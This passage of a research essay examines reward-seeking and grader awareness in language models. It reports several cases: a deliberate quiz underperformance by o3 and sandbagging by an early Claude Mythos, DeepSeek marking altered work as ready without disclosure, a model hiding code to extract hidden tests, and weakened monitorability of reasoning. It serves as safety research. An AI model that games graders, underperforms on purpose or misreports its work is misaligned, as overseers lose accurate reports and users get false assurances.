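An earlier OpenAI post, from March 2026, gives some idea of what changed before release. It covers *metagaming*, which is reasoning about oversight or feedback from outside the scenario the model has been given. Metagaming is broader than reward-seeking, because a model can think about its grader and then ignore it. It rose during o3's reinforcement learning, and in at least one test it rose while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. The late checkpoint also used odd words, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", for whatever might be judging it.

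Later training had very different effects on different tests. The table compares the late checkpoint with the released o3.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records under pressure | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| An impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| A quiz where a high score would block the model's release | 23.5% | 54.5% |

The released model behaved better on the first test, where the rate of falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI's researchers could not tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or had only stopped writing such thoughts down. On the quiz, the released model underperformed on purpose in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 1.7% at the late checkpoint.

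Metagaming appears rare in ordinary use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding program and about 0.03% of the model's turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic.

### Awareness of graders in other models

Anthropic monitored the internal activity of its own models for thoughts about grading. Højmark and colleagues note that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, this monitoring found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled attempts. Neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading in those attempts.

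Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, includes a more detailed analysis of a somewhat different version of that model. The researchers applied a *natural language autoencoder*, which turns a pattern of internal activity into a description in words, to 50 randomly chosen tokens from each coding attempt. They then used another model to judge whether the descriptions involved a grader. Because the descriptions can include made-up details, the researchers compared the results with those of simpler probes, which broadly agreed.

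The model usually seemed to represent only that a grader existed, but sometimes it also seemed to represent how the grader would react to the model's actions. This second kind of representation occurred almost entirely in tasks where the grader was another model and was more likely to be fooled. Both kinds became more common as training went on, and the model almost never mentioned either in its text.

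To find out whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed the activity associated with it. The model then did three things less often:

- presenting minor decisions as judgement calls
- drawing attention to its own good conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

The model's reward for behaviour on these tasks also fell. It mainly changed how it presented its work, and the researchers saw no marked increase in harmful behaviour.

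The model showed little awareness of a grader when Anthropic's staff used it for real work. This could mean that graders have little influence after release, or that the model behaves differently in training than in use. When the researchers rewrote some training prompts to look more like real requests, the three habits became less common. Awareness of a grader fell only modestly, however, so other features of the prompts must matter too.

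Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to monitor it. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, is one of the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its own reasoning. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Why models game tasks

Other researchers asked why models claim success on work that only looks finished. This *task gaming* might be a crude habit that a model applies everywhere, a clumsy attempt to follow instructions, or a response to what the model thinks a grader will notice.

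In one of their tests, a model had to speed up a chart-drawing program until it took less than 150 milliseconds, without changing how the charts looked. It was to mark the work as ready if it succeeded, and otherwise undo its changes and leave the work as a draft. A script on the model's own machine measured speed and appearance, but the automatic checks on the finished product measured neither because part of the system was out of order. The model could read about this fault.

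In one attempt, DeepSeek v4 Pro noticed the gap in the checks early. It considered changing the charts, rejected the idea, and twice undid changes that had altered their appearance. After more than a hundred steps, it had an honest version that took 224 milliseconds and an altered one that took 143 milliseconds but whose output was only a 7.7% match for the original. It marked the altered version as ready and did not mention in its description of the changes that the charts looked different.

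This route was uncommon, occurring in 2 of 77 attempts. Across their experiments, however, the researchers found that DeepSeek's task gaming depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability, and whether partial success would earn points, whereas a fixed habit would not vary with such beliefs.

Following instructions does not explain this behaviour well either, because some models kept improving work after being told that nobody needed it any more, or ignored explicit instructions to undo their changes. DeepSeek also seemed to mislead itself, using rough calculations and excuses to conclude that it might have succeeded. In many other cases, a model's reasoning before a misleading report contained no plan to deceive, only a remark that it would now summarise its work.

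These results fit reward-seeking but don't establish it, because a model could respond to oversight for other reasons. A person might cut corners when the boss is away because the work is tedious, for example. The models that gamed tasks most were also more likely to invent answers about a command-line tool that does not exist, even in a single reply with no task to finish, so some of the behaviour might come from a general tendency to produce whatever looks acceptable.

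### Tampering has been rare

Models have rarely changed their own scores. In the experiment Turner cites, published by Anthropic in 2024, the model altered its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02%. This fits Turner's prediction that reward optimisation will not arise spontaneously.

The study is some evidence against a strong desire for reward, but not against reward-seeking in the broader sense. The late o3 checkpoint, for example, did what it thought the grader rewarded without changing any score. A model might also avoid tampering because it expects developers to catch it, or because it has learned that interfering with such files is wrong. The model in the 2024 study is also several generations old.

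Newer models have looked for information about their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a June 2026 finding by METR that GPT-5.6 Sol had concealed code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. If the SymPy model did this, it would find out what the developers had kept from it without tampering with the score. An early version of Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. Simply pursuing the highest score would not explain that choice, and the model seems to have been considering how a person would react.

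### A toy model of how reward-seeking spreads

If thinking about the grader helps on some tasks, whether it spreads through a whole training run depends on what else the model could learn instead. A simple mathematical model sorts every attempt into one of two types, those in which the model reasons about reward and acts on it, and those in which it does not. The expected reward on a task is then

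expected reward = p × s + (1 − p) × l,

where p is the chance of a reward-seeking attempt, s is the average reward of such attempts and l is the average reward of the others. The model calls s the *reward-seeking skill* and l the *local skill*, because it assumes that l comes from habits suited to one kind of task. The *skill gap* is s − l.

Training changes all three quantities. As with the two-action policy, the log odds of a reward-seeking attempt change at a rate proportional to

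p(1 − p)(s − l).

Reward-seeking becomes more common while the skill gap is positive, but very slowly if it starts out rare. If 0.1% of attempts are reward-seeking, the model spends the other 99.9% practising the local skill and improving at it. On a single task, that skill will often catch up before reward-seeking becomes common, and once the gap has closed, training no longer favours reward-seeking.

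The outcome can change when there are many environments, meaning different kinds of training task. Guessing what a grader wants may help in all of them, while knowing how SymPy handles remainders helps in very few. Suppose that each step towards reward-seeking in one environment also produces a fraction c of that step in every other. With N environments, the push towards reward-seeking in each one is then multiplied by

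1 + (N − 1) × c.

The next table uses invented numbers. The skill gap averages 0.2 for 100 units of time and then closes, c is 0.1, and local skills do not transfer at all.

| Environments | Multiplier | Final chance of reward-seeking, starting from 1% | Final chance, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2% | 0.10% |
| 101 | 11 | 99% | 0.13% |
| 1,001 | 101 | over 99% | over 99% |

With these numbers, reward-seeking becomes dominant at about 45 environments if it starts at 1%, and at about 500 if it starts at 0.1%. The change is abrupt because each increase in p speeds up the next. A developer who added training tasks gradually might see little sign of reward-seeking until shortly before it became dominant.

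Simulations with up to 10,000 environments showed the same general pattern across different starting points and degrees of similarity between environments. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be before it became dominant.

The result depends on reward-seeking starting with an advantage and transferring at least as well as the local skills. No one has measured either in the training of a leading model. In o3's training run, successful reward hacking stayed very low while reasoning about reward increased, so any skill gap probably did not come mainly from cheating. It might have come from better guesses about what unclear tasks required, as in the SymPy case.

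Several other assumptions are doubtful:

- The two skills develop separately. In reality, a model that knows what the hidden tests check still has to be able to write the code. If reward-seeking attempts also benefited from local skills, reward-seeking could spread more easily.
- Thinking about the grader costs nothing. If developers penalise long reasoning, or if such thoughts distract the model from the task, the advantage could disappear.
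- Only reward-seeking is general. Arithmetic and careful debugging also help in many environments, and a model that learned enough skills of this kind might gain little from thinking about its grader.
- Every attempt belongs to one type or the other, and the effects of different environments simply add up.

The growth of o3's grader gap is consistent with the toy model, but it comes from one run with one mixture of tasks, so it can't be used to test the claim about variety. A better test would be to train several small models on different numbers of environments, measure the skill gap and the transfer directly, and compare the results with the equations.

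### Judging success by the grader's standard

A model that predicts its grader's verdict is evaluating its own work, and may do it well. But that verdict is not always what the user wants to know, as with the SymPy patch that restores only the missing zero.

The model's standard would also change with its beliefs about the grader. If it believed that the hidden tests contained a mistake, it might count an incorrect function as a success. If it believed that nobody was grading, it would have no obvious standard. It might work carefully, aiming for what a good grader would have rewarded, or it might stop checking its work. The measurements of reward-seeking don't show which it would do, because in all of them the model had beliefs about a grader to act on.

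A model's report on its own work can be an attempt to please a grader. When the researchers suppressed its awareness of a grader, Anthropic's model wrote less often that it had followed the user's instructions. It had written such sentences partly because graders had rewarded them, though a user might read them as the model's assessment of its work. The same could be true of an estimate that a patch has an 80% chance of working. Training with a proper scoring rule would reward the model for giving that grader accurate estimates, but a reward-seeking model might give different ones to a user it thinks prefers good news.

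Researchers could test whether a model's estimates of its own success depend on what it believes its grader rewards. They would train two copies of the model on different sets of documents. One set would describe a grader that rewards confident reports and users who want cautious ones, and the other would swap these preferences. Both copies would then estimate the chance of success for the same patches. A wide difference between their estimates would show this dependence, and the hidden test results would show how accurate each copy's estimates were.
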